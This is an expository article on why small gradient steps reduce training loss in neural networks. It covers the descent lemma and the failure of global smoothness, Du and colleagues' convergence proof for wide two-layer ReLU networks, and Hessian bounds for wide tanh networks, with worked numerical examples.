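# Why small gradient steps reduce the loss in wide neural networks: Taylor bounds, smoothness and their limits

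## The descent lemma and why neural networks do not satisfy it globally

Gradient descent is the basic method for training a neural network. It repeatedly moves the weights a short way in the direction that reduces the training error fastest. The steps must be shorter where the error surface curves more sharply, because a step that starts downhill can overshoot and end at a higher error than it began. The standard tool for ruling this out is an inequality called the descent lemma, which uses a bound on curvature to determine how large a step can be and how much it is guaranteed to reduce the error. Many proofs that gradient descent can fit the training data with a very wide network use this inequality or a modified form of it. However, the lemma assumes a curvature bound that neural networks generally do not have over their whole weight space.

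### The network, its loss and its derivatives

A feedforward network passes an input vector x through a chain of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by a matrix of weights and then applies a fixed scalar function σ, the activation function, to every entry of the result. In the form that Liu, Zhu and Belkin (2021), in *Loss landscapes and optimization in over-parameterized non-linear systems and neural networks*, work with, layer l computes

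α⁽ˡ⁾ = σ( W⁽ˡ⁾ α⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾ / √m ), starting from α⁽⁰⁾ = x,

and the last layer's output is the prediction f(w; x). Here m is the width, the number of units in a hidden layer (the first layer divides by the square root of the input dimension instead), and w is one long vector that collects all the weights. The depth D counts the weight matrices. Dividing by √m keeps the sums at a steady size when the weights start as independent random numbers and the layer grows wide. Common activation functions are tanh, which is smooth, and the ReLU, which returns its argument when that is positive and zero otherwise.

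The training data consist of n inputs xᵢ with targets yᵢ, taken here to be single numbers. The residual rᵢ = f(w; xᵢ) − yᵢ is the error on example i, and the training loss is

L(w) = ½ Σ rᵢ² = ½‖r‖².

The loss here is a sum over the n examples. Many papers use the average instead, which divides the loss and all its derivatives by n and so multiplies the permitted step size by n. One step of gradient descent replaces w with w − η∇L(w), where the gradient ∇L is the vector of the loss's partial derivatives and η is the step size, or learning rate.

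By the chain rule, ∇L = Jᵀr, where the Jacobian J has one row per training example and one column per weight, and row i holds the derivatives of f(w; xᵢ). The squared length of the gradient is therefore rᵀJJᵀr. The n-by-n matrix K = JJᵀ is called the tangent kernel. Its entry (i, j) is the inner product of the gradients of outputs i and j, and it measures how much a weight change meant to move one output also moves the other. Liu and colleagues use K to bound the gradient from below: ‖∇L‖² ≥ 2λL, where λ is the smallest eigenvalue of K. If λ is positive, the gradient cannot vanish while any training error remains. λ can be positive only if there are at least as many weights as examples, because otherwise K is singular.

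The Hessian ∇²L, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, describes the loss's curvature. For a unit vector d, the curvature along d is dᵀ∇²L d. The Hessian is symmetric, so its eigenvalues are real, and the largest is the maximum curvature along any direction. *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (Cohen, Kaur and colleagues, 2021) calls this eigenvalue the sharpness. The norm of the Hessian is the largest eigenvalue in absolute value, so it also accounts for strong downward curvature.

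### From Taylor's theorem to a safe step size

We need almost no assumptions to show that some small enough gradient step lowers the loss. Weissmann (2026) gives a short argument in *Introduction to stochastic gradient methods*. To first order in η, a gradient step changes the loss by −η‖∇L‖², and the error in this estimate shrinks faster than η does. So if the gradient is not zero, the loss falls when η is small enough. But the argument does not show how small η must be, and the threshold could fall towards zero during training. To choose a usable step size, we need to control the error term.

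The descent lemma assumes that the loss L is β-smooth, meaning that its gradient changes by at most β times the distance moved: ‖∇L(w) − ∇L(w′)‖ ≤ β‖w − w′‖ for all w and w′. If L is twice differentiable, this is equivalent to its Hessian having norm at most β everywhere.

Take a step d from w and look at the loss along the way, φ(t) = L(w + td), with t running from 0 to 1. Its first derivative is φ′(t) = ∇L(w + td)·d and its second is φ″(t) = dᵀ∇²L(w + td)d. Taylor's theorem with an integral remainder states that φ(1) = φ(0) + φ′(0) + ∫₀¹ (1 − t)φ″(t) dt, which in terms of the loss is

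L(w + d) = L(w) + ∇L(w)·d + ∫₀¹ (1 − t) dᵀ∇²L(w + td)d dt.

This is an exact identity. Now suppose that no eigenvalue of the Hessian exceeds β at any point between w and w + d. Then the integrand is at most (1 − t)β‖d‖², and since 1 − t integrates to ½,

L(w + d) ≤ L(w) + ∇L(w)·d + (β/2)‖d‖².

Garrigos and Gower (2023), in *Handbook of Convergence Theorems for (Stochastic) Gradient Methods*, reach the same bound without second derivatives. They write the change in the loss as an integral of the gradient along the segment and use smoothness to limit how far the gradient at w + td can drift from its starting value, namely βt‖d‖. Either way, putting d = −η∇L(w) gives the descent lemma:

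L(w − η∇L(w)) ≤ L(w) − η(1 − ηβ/2)‖∇L(w)‖².

The first-order term lowers the loss by η‖∇L‖², which is proportional to the step size, while curvature can raise it by at most ½βη²‖∇L‖², which is proportional to the step size squared. The two are equal at η = 2/β, so every positive step size below 2/β lowers the loss unless the gradient is already zero. The guaranteed decrease is quadratic in η and zero at 0 and 2/β, so it is largest midway, at η = 1/β, where it equals ‖∇L‖²/(2β). Damian, Nichani and Lee (2023), in *Self-Stabilization*, note that 1/β is a popular rule for choosing a learning rate for this reason. Above 2/β, the lemma no longer guarantees a decrease, but the loss may still fall.

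The lemma is attractive for neural networks because its derivation does not assume convexity. The decreases it guarantees can also be summed over T steps. Because the loss cannot fall below zero, they total at most the initial loss L(w0), so the smallest squared gradient norm among those steps is at most L(w0) divided by Tη(1 − ηβ/2). The gradient must therefore become small as T grows. This does not guarantee that the loss itself becomes small, and arguments for that use the smallest eigenvalue of the tangent kernel.

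The integral in the proof runs over the whole segment from the old weights to the new ones, so β has to bound the curvature at every point of that segment. The sharpness at the starting weights alone does not guarantee that a step of any particular size will reduce the loss. Cohen and colleagues describe the weakest guarantee of this kind as a decrease whenever the local sharpness is below 2/η, but that is a theorem only if "local" covers the full length of the step. The condition is somewhat circular, because the segment depends on η and the permitted η depends on the curvature along the segment. A proof can avoid this by first fixing a radius R, then finding a β that holds within distance R of w, and then taking η below both 2/β and R/‖∇L(w)‖.

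### A quadratic with two curvatures

On a quadratic function the curvature is the same everywhere, including along the segment each step covers, so the threshold 2/β is exact. Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a quadratic whose curvatures are 20 and 1, which can be written as L(x, y) = ½(20x² + y²), with its minimum at the origin. Gradient descent updates each coordinate separately, multiplying a coordinate with curvature a by 1 − ηa at every step, and so by (1 − ηa)ᵗ after t steps. The largest curvature is 20, so the threshold is 2/20 = 0.1.

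With η = 0.09, each step multiplies x by −0.8 and y by 0.91. The steep coordinate, x, crosses the valley at each step, but both coordinates shrink toward zero. Starting from (1, 1), the function falls from 10.5 to about 6.8 after one step and to about 0.19 after ten. With η = 0.11, each step multiplies x by −1.2 and y by 0.89. The flat coordinate, y, still shrinks, but x oscillates with growing swings. From the same start, the function rises to about 14.8 after one step and to about 383 after ten.

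At η = 1/β = 0.05, the factor for x is exactly zero, so one step reaches the minimum in the steep direction. The coordinate in the flat direction shrinks by only 5% per step, because the sharpest curvature limits the step size for every direction, including those that could safely take much longer steps.

When the step size is above the threshold, divergence can take many steps to appear. Suppose gradient descent starts at (0.01, 1), almost on the valley floor, again with η = 0.11. The function falls from about 0.50 to 0.087 over the first ten steps, because progress in y outweighs the oscillation in x, which is still tiny. It rises at the eleventh step and then grows without limit. So a falling loss over a few steps is poor evidence that the step size satisfies the lemma's condition.

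### Where a network's curvature comes from

For a network the Hessian changes from point to point, and the squared loss allows a useful split. The gradient is Jᵀr, and both factors depend on the weights. Differentiating once more with the product rule gives the decomposition that Liu and colleagues use:

∇²L = JᵀJ + Σ rᵢ∇²fᵢ,

where ∇²fᵢ is the matrix of second derivatives of the network's output on example i. The term JᵀJ is the Gauss–Newton term. It contains only first derivatives of the network, it never has a negative eigenvalue, and its non-zero eigenvalues coincide with those of the tangent kernel JJᵀ. The remainder weights the network's own second derivatives by the residuals. For losses other than the squared error, a matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the outputs appears between Jᵀ and J, and first derivatives of the loss replace the residuals.

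In linear regression the outputs are linear in the weights. Every ∇²fᵢ is then zero, J is constant, and the largest eigenvalue of JᵀJ serves as β for the whole space. A network with several trainable layers loses both simplifications. What survives is a bound at each point:

sharpness ≤ ‖J‖² + √n · ‖r‖ · maxᵢ‖∇²fᵢ‖.

This bound follows from the triangle inequality and because the absolute residuals sum to at most √n‖r‖. Bounding the Jacobian, the residuals and the network's second derivatives along a step is therefore enough to bound the curvature there. At weights that fit the data exactly, the residuals are zero, so only the Gauss–Newton term remains.

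The same split explains why proofs for large networks do not rely on convexity. Liu and colleagues consider a single training example and weights that fit it exactly. Arbitrarily close to those weights, the residual is slightly positive at some points and slightly negative at others, so the remainder term appears with both signs. The Gauss–Newton term has rank one, so it cannot cancel negative curvature in every direction. Under a mild condition on the rank of the network's own Hessian, the loss therefore has a direction of negative curvature at points arbitrarily close to the solution.

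### No single β covers all weights

The smallest example that shows the failure has two weights:

L(u, v) = ½(uv − 1)².

In *Product-Stability*, Gan (2026) interprets losses that depend on the product of two weights, u and v, as two-layer linear networks with a single neuron. With input 1 and target 1, the output is uv and the residual is uv − 1. The Jacobian is the row (v, u), and the tangent kernel is u² + v². The Hessian has v² and u² on the diagonal and 2uv − 1 off the diagonal.

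At u = v = a, the Hessian has eigenvalues 3a² − 1 along (1, 1) and 1 − a² along (1, −1). For a² above ½, the sharpness is 3a² − 1. It equals 2 at a = 1, where the loss is zero, and 299 at a = 10, where the Gauss–Newton term contributes 200 and the residual term 99. The sharpness grows without bound as a increases, so no global smoothness constant β exists. The loss is also not convex, because 1 − a² is negative for a above 1. At a = 1.1, just past the minimum, the curvature along (1, −1) is −0.21.

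A step size of 0.1 is a tenth of 2/β when β is the sharpness at a = 1. But from a = 10, one gradient step with this step size moves both weights from 10 to −89 and raises the loss from about 4,900 to about 31 million.

The curvature at the start of a step is not enough to guarantee that the loss falls. At u = v = 0.5 the eigenvalues are 0.75 and −0.25, which suggests that any step size below 2.67 is safe. But with η = 2.5, both weights move to about 1.44, where the sharpness is 5.2, and the loss doubles from 0.28 to 0.57. We can avoid this error by bounding the sharpness over a region that contains the whole step. Between a = 0.5 and a = 1 the sharpness never exceeds 2, and no step size below 1 carries the weights from a = 0.5 past a = 1. With β = 2 and η = 0.5, the lemma guarantees a loss of at most 0.21 after the step, and the actual loss is 0.14.

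A low loss does not by itself keep the weights in a region where the sharpness is bounded. The loss is zero along the entire hyperbola uv = 1, and Gan shows that for this kind of loss the sharpness at a minimum is proportional to u² + v². This sum is 100.01 at u = 10, v = 0.1, and it grows without bound further along the curve. So even if the loss never rises during training, that alone does not rule out the weights drifting into regions of arbitrarily high sharpness.

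Depth makes the growth faster. Sun (2019), in *Optimization for deep learning*, uses the D-factor version ½(w₁w₂…w_D − 1)² to explain exploding and vanishing gradients. When every weight is 2, each entry of the gradient is 2ᴰ⁻¹ times the residual, and when every weight is ½, the entries are exponentially small in D. For D = 10, the Hessian split gives a sharpness of 10 when every weight is 1 and about 5 million when every weight is 2. The highest-degree terms in the Hessian have degree 2D − 2 in the weights, the same degree that Mu and Klabjan (2026), in *Convergence Guarantees of Gradient Descent for Neural Networks via Generalized Lipschitz Smoothness*, obtain in a general bound for D-layer networks with smooth activations.

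The same problem occurs in models more complex than products of numbers, and with losses other than the squared loss. *Recent Advances in Non-convex Smoothness Conditions* (2024), a review, cites proofs that global smoothness fails for one-dimensional feedforward networks with three hidden layers, and for one-dimensional recurrent networks, which apply the same weights repeatedly, with three time steps. *Global Convergence and Stability of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2021) gives an example with four weights in a chain, a sigmoid output, cross-entropy loss and a penalty of half the sum of squared weights. Even with the penalty, the gradient is not globally Lipschitz. However, the penalty does ensure that a bound on the loss also bounds the weights, because cross-entropy is never negative and so the penalized loss is at least half the squared norm of the weights. A bound on the unpenalized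 ½(uv − 1)² does not bound u and v.

ReLU networks can also violate smoothness at moderate weights. *Why Smooth Stability Assumptions Fail for ReLU Learning* (2025) considers one neuron with weight w and bias b, an input x, a non-zero target y and the squared loss. Where wx + b is negative, the neuron outputs zero, so the loss is constant and the gradient is zero. Where wx + b is barely positive, the gradient is close to −y(x, 1). The gradient therefore jumps by a fixed amount over an arbitrarily short distance, and no finite β works on any region that contains part of the boundary wx + b = 0, however small. Smoothness can still hold as long as the neuron stays on one side of the boundary.

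For smooth activations, the curvature is finite on every bounded set, so the usual approach is to assume that the weights stay in a bounded set. Sun's survey gives the rule of thumb that gradient descent with a suitable constant step size converges if all its iterates are bounded, but notes that this is an odd assumption because nobody knows in advance whether it will hold. In general, convergence can fail without it. *Gradient Descent in the Absence of Global Lipschitz Continuity of the Gradients* (2022) constructs a function of one variable, bounded below and with a locally Lipschitz derivative, on which gradient descent drives the function value to infinity while the gradient tends to zero.

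A proof based on the descent lemma can therefore either show that the weights stay in a region where a single smoothness constant β holds, or let β grow with the weights and shrink the step size to match. Proofs for wide networks take the first approach, because a very wide network can fit the data while its weights hardly move. Mu and Klabjan take the second. With ReLU activations, confining the weights is not enough by itself, because even a small region can contain boundaries where the gradient jumps.

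## Two-layer ReLU networks: an early convergence proof from 2018

Despite these jumps in the gradient, Du, Poczós and colleagues (2018) proved in *Gradient Descent Provably Optimizes Over-Parameterized Neural Networks* that gradient descent reduces the training loss of a very wide two-layer ReLU network at every step and drives it to zero. Their proof relies on a count of the neurons whose activation can switch on or off during training, rather than a bound on the curvature.

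### What the Hessian misses at a kink

The simplest function with a kink is |x|. Its slope is 1 to the right of zero and −1 to the left, and its second derivative is zero everywhere except at x = 0, where it does not exist. Arora, Li and Panigrahi (2022), in *Understanding Gradient Descent on Edge of Stability in Deep Learning*, use it to show why curvature at the iterates is a poor guide to whether the loss will keep falling. If gradient descent with step size η starts at x = cη, with c between 0 and 1, the first step moves x to cη − η = −(1 − c)η. The slope there is −1, so the second step brings x back to cη. The loss alternates between cη and (1 − c)η forever, even though the sharpness is zero at every iterate, which is below 2/η for any step size.

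The descent lemma does not apply because every step crosses the kink. To first order, the step from cη should lower the loss by η. The loss actually changes by (1 − 2c)η, so the estimate is off by 2(1 − c)η, which is the jump in slope multiplied by the distance travelled past the kink. For a smooth function the error is only of order η². Here it is proportional to η, as is the predicted decrease, so a smaller step size shrinks the oscillation but does not end it.

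A ReLU network with a single weight w can behave in the same way. Let the output be max(wx, 0), with inputs 1 and −1 and a target of −1 for both. The squared loss is then 1 + |w| + w²/2. Its second derivative is 1 wherever it exists, so any step size below 2 would seem safe under the rule η < 2/β. But with η = 0.5, a step from w = 0.1 moves to w = −0.45 and raises the loss from 1.105 to 1.551. Later iterates approach a cycle between 1/3 and −1/3, where the loss is about 1.39, compared with the minimum of 1 at the kink, w = 0.

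### The network and the theorem

Du and colleagues study a network with one hidden layer of m neurons,

f(w; x) = (1/√m) Σₖ aₖ σ(wₖ·x),

where σ is the ReLU, wₖ is the weight vector of neuron k and aₖ is its output weight. They draw each wₖ from a standard Gaussian and each aₖ as +1 or −1 at random. They then train only the wₖ, using full-batch gradient descent on the loss ½‖r‖², summed over the n examples. Every input has length 1 and the targets are bounded.

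Neuron k is active on input xᵢ if wₖ·xᵢ ≥ 0. An active neuron contributes aₖxᵢ/√m to the gradient of output i, and an inactive one contributes nothing. The tangent kernel therefore has a simple form:

Kᵢⱼ = (xᵢ·xⱼ) × (the fraction of neurons active on both xᵢ and xⱼ).

The kernel depends on the weights only through these on-off patterns. As long as no pattern changes, the outputs are linear in the weights and the loss is a convex quadratic whose Hessian is just the Gauss–Newton term JᵀJ. The diagonal entries of K are at most 1, so its largest eigenvalue is at most n. The sharpness is therefore at most n wherever the Hessian exists, even at very large weights. This bound doesn't cover the kinks, where a pattern changes, so it isn't a global smoothness constant, which neural networks generally lack.

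As the width grows, the kernel at initialisation approaches a fixed matrix K∞, in which the fraction of neurons becomes a probability under the Gaussian distribution. For inputs of length 1, *Fine-Grained Analysis of Optimization and Generalization for Overparameterized Two-Layer Neural Networks* (2019) gives the closed form

K∞ᵢⱼ = (xᵢ·xⱼ)(π − arccos(xᵢ·xⱼ)) / 2π.

The diagonal entries of K∞ are all ½. Its smallest eigenvalue, λ0, is 0.5 for two inputs at right angles and about 0.035 for two inputs 10 degrees apart. Nearly parallel inputs are hard to fit separately because a weight change that moves one output moves the other by almost the same amount.

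Du and colleagues prove that λ0 is positive whenever no two inputs are parallel. Each input xᵢ defines a function of a weight vector w, equal to xᵢ when w·xᵢ ≥ 0 and to zero otherwise, and K∞ is the matrix of inner products of these functions. K∞ is singular only if some linear combination of the functions, with coefficients not all zero, vanishes for almost every w. Because of the ReLU's kink, function i jumps as w crosses the hyperplane perpendicular to xᵢ. Non-parallel inputs have different hyperplanes, so at most points of hyperplane i the other functions do not jump and cannot cancel the jump in function i. Every coefficient must therefore be zero. With a linear activation there would be no jumps, and the kernel would be singular whenever n exceeded the input dimension.

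The theorem allows a failure probability δ over the random initial weights. It requires λ0 > 0, a width m of at least a constant times n⁶/(λ0⁴δ³), and a step size η of at most a constant times λ0/n². Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the residuals satisfy

‖r(t)‖² ≤ (1 − ηλ0/2)ᵗ ‖r(0)‖² for every step t.

At the largest permitted step size, reducing the loss to a fraction ε of its initial value takes on the order of (n²/λ0²) log(1/ε) steps. The required width does not depend on ε, so a single finite network can reach any accuracy. The result holds even when the labels are random. But the required width is enormous. With n = 1,000 and λ0 = 0.1, n⁶/λ0⁴ is already 10²². Du and colleagues used only simple probability bounds and expected sharper ones to reduce the width.

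### Expanding the predictions over one step

The proof follows the network's n predictions, each of which has exactly one correct value. Another natural way to prove convergence is to show that the weights approach a solution, but the lecture notes *Global convergence of Gradient Descent* (Du and Rangarajan, 2022) explain that this is awkward here. A very wide network can fit the data with many different weight vectors, so there is no single solution to measure the distance to.

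Let Δ be the change in the vector of predictions over one step. The new residual vector is r + Δ, so

‖r(t+1)‖² = ‖r(t)‖² + 2r(t)·Δ + ‖Δ‖².

This is exact because the squared error is a quadratic function of the predictions, and it requires no second derivative with respect to the weights. We still need to estimate Δ, which would equal −ηKr if no neuron changed its pattern.

To allow for neurons switching on or off, Du and colleagues fix a radius R and sort the neurons separately for each input. A neuron is safe for xᵢ if |wₖ(0)·xᵢ| ≥ R at initialisation, and at risk otherwise. Since xᵢ has length 1, moving wₖ by less than R changes wₖ·xᵢ by less than R. A safe neuron therefore cannot switch while its weights stay less than R from their initial values, but an at-risk neuron might switch many times or never.

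The safe neurons contribute exactly what the linear formula predicts. The change in predictions is therefore

Δ = −η(K − P)r + e,

where the matrix P is the at-risk neurons' share of the kernel and e is the change those neurons actually cause. Substituting this into the middle term gives

‖r(t+1)‖² = ‖r‖² − 2η rᵀKr + (2η rᵀPr + 2r·e) + ‖Δ‖².

The tangent-kernel term lowers the error. The bracket collects the effect of possible flips, and the last term is quadratic in the step.

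### Bounding the three terms

At initialisation wₖ·xᵢ is a standard normal variable, whose density is at most 1/√(2π). The probability that it lies within R of zero is therefore at most 2R/√(2π), or about 0.8R. With R = 0.01, fewer than 1% of neurons are at risk for a given input, on average. Du and colleagues sum over all neurons and inputs, then apply Markov's inequality, which bounds the chance that a non-negative quantity far exceeds its mean. They conclude that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the number of at-risk neuron-input pairs is at most a constant times mnR/δ.

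The gradient with respect to wₖ has length at most √(n/m)‖r‖, and the ReLU's output never changes by more than its input, even across the kink. Since the output carries a factor of 1/√m, each of those neurons can change one prediction by at most η√n‖r‖/m in a step. Combined with the count of such neurons, this bounds the flip bracket by a constant times η(n²R/δ)‖r‖².

The same count also bounds how much the kernel changes. At initialisation each entry of K is an average over m independent neurons, so Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on such averages, puts K within λ0/4 of K∞ once m is at least of order (n²/λ0²) log(n/δ). After initialisation, an entry can change only when a neuron flips on one of its two inputs, so the total drift is at most a constant times n²R/δ. Du and colleagues choose R = cδλ0/n², with c small enough to keep the drift below λ0/4. The smallest eigenvalue of K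 then stays above λ0/2, and the tangent-kernel term lowers the squared error by at least ηλ0‖r‖².

For the quadratic term, adding the largest possible change from every neuron gives ‖Δ‖² ≤ η²n²‖r‖². Altogether,

‖r(t+1)‖² ≤ (1 − ηλ0 + Cηn²R/δ + η²n²)‖r(t)‖²,

for some constant C. If c is small enough, the flip term is at most ηλ0/4. If η is at most λ0/(4n²), so is the quadratic term. Half of the original decrease is left, which is the factor 1 − ηλ0/2 in the theorem.

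The quadratic term corresponds to the curvature term in the descent lemma, and a smaller step size reduces it relative to the decrease. The flip term is proportional to η, as the error was for |x|, so a smaller step size does not reduce it relative to the decrease. It is small only when R is small, that is, when the weights stay close to their initial values.

The step-size condition is stricter than necessary for a fixed kernel. If K never changed, the quadratic term would be η²‖Kr‖², which is at most η²‖K‖ rᵀKr. Any step size up to 1/‖K‖, which is at least 1/n, would then preserve at least half of the tangent-kernel term's decrease. Du and colleagues instead compare a worst-case bound on the quadratic term with the smallest eigenvalue, which multiplies the allowed step size by a further factor of λ0/n.

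### The induction on distance from the start

All of these bounds assume that each wₖ stays within R of its initial value. To prove that it does, Du and colleagues add up the lengths of the steps. Step t moves neuron k by at most η√(n/m)‖r(t)‖. If the residuals have been shrinking at the rate in the theorem, these lengths are bounded by a geometric series, and the total is at most

R′ = 4√n ‖r(0)‖ / (λ0√m).

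The step size cancels, because smaller steps mean proportionally more of them. R′ also does not grow with the number of steps.

The bound on the residuals then follows by induction. It holds trivially at step 0. Suppose it holds at steps 0 to t. The bound limits the lengths of all the steps taken so far, including the one from t to t + 1, so both w(t) and w(t+1) lie within R′ of the start. If R′ < R, no safe neuron has flipped and the kernel's smallest eigenvalue is still above λ0/2. The one-step inequality therefore applies, and the bound holds at step t + 1.

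Small movement guarantees the decrease and the decrease guarantees small movement, but the argument is not circular because the two statements concern different times. The position at step t + 1 depends only on gradients at steps 0 to t, whose sizes the induction has already bounded. The radius R does not depend on the path, since the data and δ determine it before training starts. The width is then chosen so that R′ < R.

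This last condition accounts for the sixth power of n. The initial squared residual is of order n/δ with high probability, so R′ is of order n/(λ0√(mδ)). For R′ to be less than cδλ0/n², the width m must be at least of order n⁶/(λ0⁴δ³).

A second possible gap is that the trained weights depend on the random initial weights and the data, so they are no longer independent Gaussian vectors, and a probability bound for Gaussian weights would not apply to them directly. Du and colleagues avoid this by using only the initial weights to decide which neurons are at risk. The resulting count of at-risk neurons holds for every set of weights within R of the start, including any of these that gradient descent reaches.

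The proof depends on the geometric rate. If the residual norm fell only like 1/t, the sum of the step lengths could grow like log t, and the bound on weight movement would eventually exceed R for any fixed width.

The network can fit arbitrary targets even though no neuron moves far. Each neuron moves by an amount of order 1/√m, and the output multiplies the effect by another 1/√m, so each neuron changes a prediction by an amount of order 1/m. Gradient descent moves the m neurons in a coordinated way, so their combined effect does not vanish as the width grows. The number of neurons at risk of flipping within R′ can grow like √m, but as a fraction of the network it shrinks like 1/√m. This regime is known as lazy training.

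Du and colleagues also analyze training both layers, but only for gradient flow, the limit of infinitely small steps. Training the output weights adds a second matrix to the kernel. This matrix has no negative eigenvalues, so it cannot lower the guaranteed convergence rate, but the proof must also bound how far the output weights move.

### Earlier and later work on activation patterns

The observation that few activation patterns change in a wide network came from an earlier paper, *Learning Overparameterized Neural Networks via Stochastic Gradient Descent on Structured Data* (Li and Liang, 2018). The paper studies a two-layer ReLU classifier with fixed output weights and cross-entropy loss, trained on data from well-separated clusters. It compares the true gradient with a "pseudo gradient" in which every neuron keeps its initial activation pattern. For a limited number of steps, the two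 are identical for most neurons. The paper also shows that the pseudo gradient is large unless the classification error is small, so gradient descent keeps making progress.

Li and Liang needed a width that grows polynomially with 1/ε, where ε is the target error. This is because they bounded each neuron's gradient by the same quantity throughout training, so their bound on how far its weights can move grows in proportion to the number of steps. Reaching a smaller error requires more steps, which in turn require a wider network to keep the activation patterns fixed. Du and colleagues removed the width's dependence on ε by using the fact that the gradients shrink along with the residuals.

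Du and colleagues also list as an improvement that their step size does not depend on m, while Li and Liang's is proportional to 1/m. Most of this difference comes from scaling. Li and Liang do not multiply the output by 1/√m, and they start with weights smaller by that factor. Rescaling their weights to match Du and colleagues' setup multiplies the step size by m, which leaves only a dependence on log m.

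Li and Liang also measured how much the activation patterns changed during training. They used synthetic data with 1,000 dimensions, ten classes and 1,000 training points. After 400 steps, fewer than 10% of activations differed from their initial state, and the weights had moved by less than a tenth of their initial norm. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, the effect was weaker but became clearer as they widened the network. These experiments support the mechanism at widths far below those that Du and colleagues' theorem requires.

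Later proofs show that nearly fixed activation patterns are sufficient for convergence but not necessary. *Convergence of Shallow ReLU Networks on Weakly Interacting Data* (Dana, Pillaud-Vivien and Bach, 2025) proves that gradient flow can fit the data with only about log n neurons if the inputs are nearly orthogonal. For random inputs, this requires a dimension of order n². The weights may move far from their initial values. The proof requires only that each example keeps at least one active neuron with an output weight of the right sign.

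*A Minimal ReLU Classifier on Non-Linearly Separable Data* (Nguyen, Yadav and colleagues, 2026) analyses a network with two hidden neurons, trained on three points with the logistic loss. The sign of a shared bias determines whether the neurons are active on the middle point. This bias fluctuates around zero during training, so gradient descent keeps crossing the kink. The loss still tends to zero at the rate 5/(ηt), as long as the weights stay in a region where each outer point activates exactly one neuron. Within that region, each activation pattern gives a convex problem, and a single direction in weight space classifies all three points correctly under every pattern. The loss |x| has no such shared direction, because gradient steps from the two sides of its kink go in opposite directions.

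## Smooth activations: bounding the Hessian by the Jacobian and the width

Activations such as tanh have no kinks, so a short step changes the predictions by a linear amount plus an error of order η². The error proportional to η, which Du and colleagues had to control by counting neurons, disappears. The descent lemma then applies wherever we can bound the curvature, and the Hessian split gives such a bound at each point:

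sharpness ≤ ‖J‖² + √n · ‖r‖ · maxᵢ‖∇²fᵢ‖.

Between 2019 and 2021, several papers proved convergence by combining upper bounds on the derivatives, which determine a safe step size, with a lower bound on the gradient, which ensures that the loss goes to zero. Width helps because a network's second derivatives shrink as it gets wider, while its first derivatives do not.

### Why the second derivatives shrink

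Liu, Zhu and Belkin (2020), in *On the linearity of large non-linear models*, start with one hidden layer. Take Du and colleagues' network, f(w; x) = (1/√m) Σₖ aₖσ(wₖ·x) with each aₖ fixed at +1 or −1, but with a smooth activation σ. The gradient with respect to wₖ is aₖσ′(wₖ·x)x/√m, so the squared length of the whole gradient is

‖∇f‖² = ‖x‖² · (1/m) Σₖ σ′(wₖ·x)².

This is an average over the neurons, and it stays of order 1 however wide the network is. For the second derivatives, no product of weights from two different neurons appears in f, so the Hessian has one block per neuron and zeros elsewhere. The block for neuron k is aₖσ″(wₖ·x)xxᵀ/√m. The norm of such a matrix is the norm of its largest block:

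‖∇²f‖ = (‖x‖²/√m) · maxₖ |σ″(wₖ·x)|.

The gradient combines small contributions from all m neurons, while the Hessian norm depends only on the largest contribution from a single neuron. Suppose the weights move a total distance s and x has length 1. As in the ReLU network, the neurons' small first-order effects can add up, here to a change of order s in the output. Each neuron's second-order effect depends on the square of the distance its weights move, and these squares sum to s² however we divide the movement among the neurons. With the factor 1/√m, the second-order effects total at most order s²/√m.

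In a deep network, weights in different layers multiply each other, so the Hessian is no longer block-diagonal. Liu and colleagues therefore look at how sensitive the output is to each hidden unit, which gives a vector for every layer with one entry per unit. The Hessian norm is at most the largest entry of these vectors, multiplied by factors that do not grow with the width m, plus a term of order 1/√m from training the output weights. The size of the gradient depends on the vectors' Euclidean length. With Gaussian initial weights and a linear output layer, each entry is of order 1/√m up to logarithmic factors, but the whole vector has length of order 1.

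Therefore, with high probability, ‖∇²f‖ is of order 1/√m throughout any ball of fixed radius R around the initial weights. The result also covers convolutional networks, which apply the same small set of weights at every position of an image, and residual networks, which add each layer's input to its output. In every case, m is the width of the narrowest hidden layer.

The constant in front of 1/√m can be very large. Liu and colleagues (2021) give its dependence on the radius R as R³⁽ᴰ⁻¹⁾, where D − 1 is the number of hidden layers. With five hidden layers and R = 10, this factor is 10¹⁵. The two-layer network with fixed output weights has no such factor, and its bound holds for all weights.

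Width alone does not make the second derivatives small. If we apply a non-linear function φ to the output of a wide network f, the Hessian of φ(f) contains the term φ″(f)∇f∇fᵀ, which stays of order 1 at any width. A narrow layer in the middle of the network has a similar effect, even if that layer is linear, because the output depends strongly on each of its few units.

Wide networks are nearly linear because their second derivatives are small over the whole distance the weights travel during training. A common explanation is that the weights hardly move, but Liu and colleagues object that this depends on how we measure the movement. A single weight moves by an amount of order 1/√m, but the error of the linear approximation depends on the Euclidean distance over all the weights, which does not shrink with the width. If G is an upper bound on ‖J‖, the vector of predictions changes by at most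 G per unit of distance, so any solution is at least ‖r(0)‖/G away from the start. In the network with a non-linear output, each weight also changes very little, yet the tangent kernel changes by an amount of order 1. Small changes in individual weights are therefore not enough to make a network nearly linear.

### A tanh network whose loss falls at every step

Consider this two-layer network with tanh activations, m = 10,000 neurons and n = 100 inputs of length 1, and suppose that the initial residual norm is 10. The slope of tanh is at most 1, so each row of the Jacobian has length at most 1 and ‖J‖² is at most 100. The second derivative of tanh is at most 4/(3√3), or about 0.77, so each ∇²fᵢ has norm at most 0.77/√10,000 = 0.0077. As long as the residual norm is at most 10,

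sharpness ≤ 100 + 10 × 10 × 0.0077 = 100.77.

With β = 100.77, the descent lemma allows every step size below 2/β, or about 0.0198.

The bound assumes that the residual norm stays at or below 10 along the whole step, which we can check by increasing the step size gradually from zero. The loss falls at first. If it first returned to its starting value at some step size below 0.0198, the residual norm would have been at most 10 up to that point. The curvature bound would then have held, and the descent lemma would put the loss strictly below its starting value, which is a contradiction. The loss therefore stays below its starting value for the whole step, so the next step starts with a residual norm below 10 and the same argument applies.

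The loss therefore falls at every step unless the gradient is zero. This holds however far the weights move, because the bounds on the first and second derivatives apply everywhere when the output weights are fixed.

The width m hardly matters here. The residual term in the bound is 77/√m, so even with a single neuron and the same initial residuals, the sharpness is at most 177. Every step size below 0.0113 then lowers the loss.

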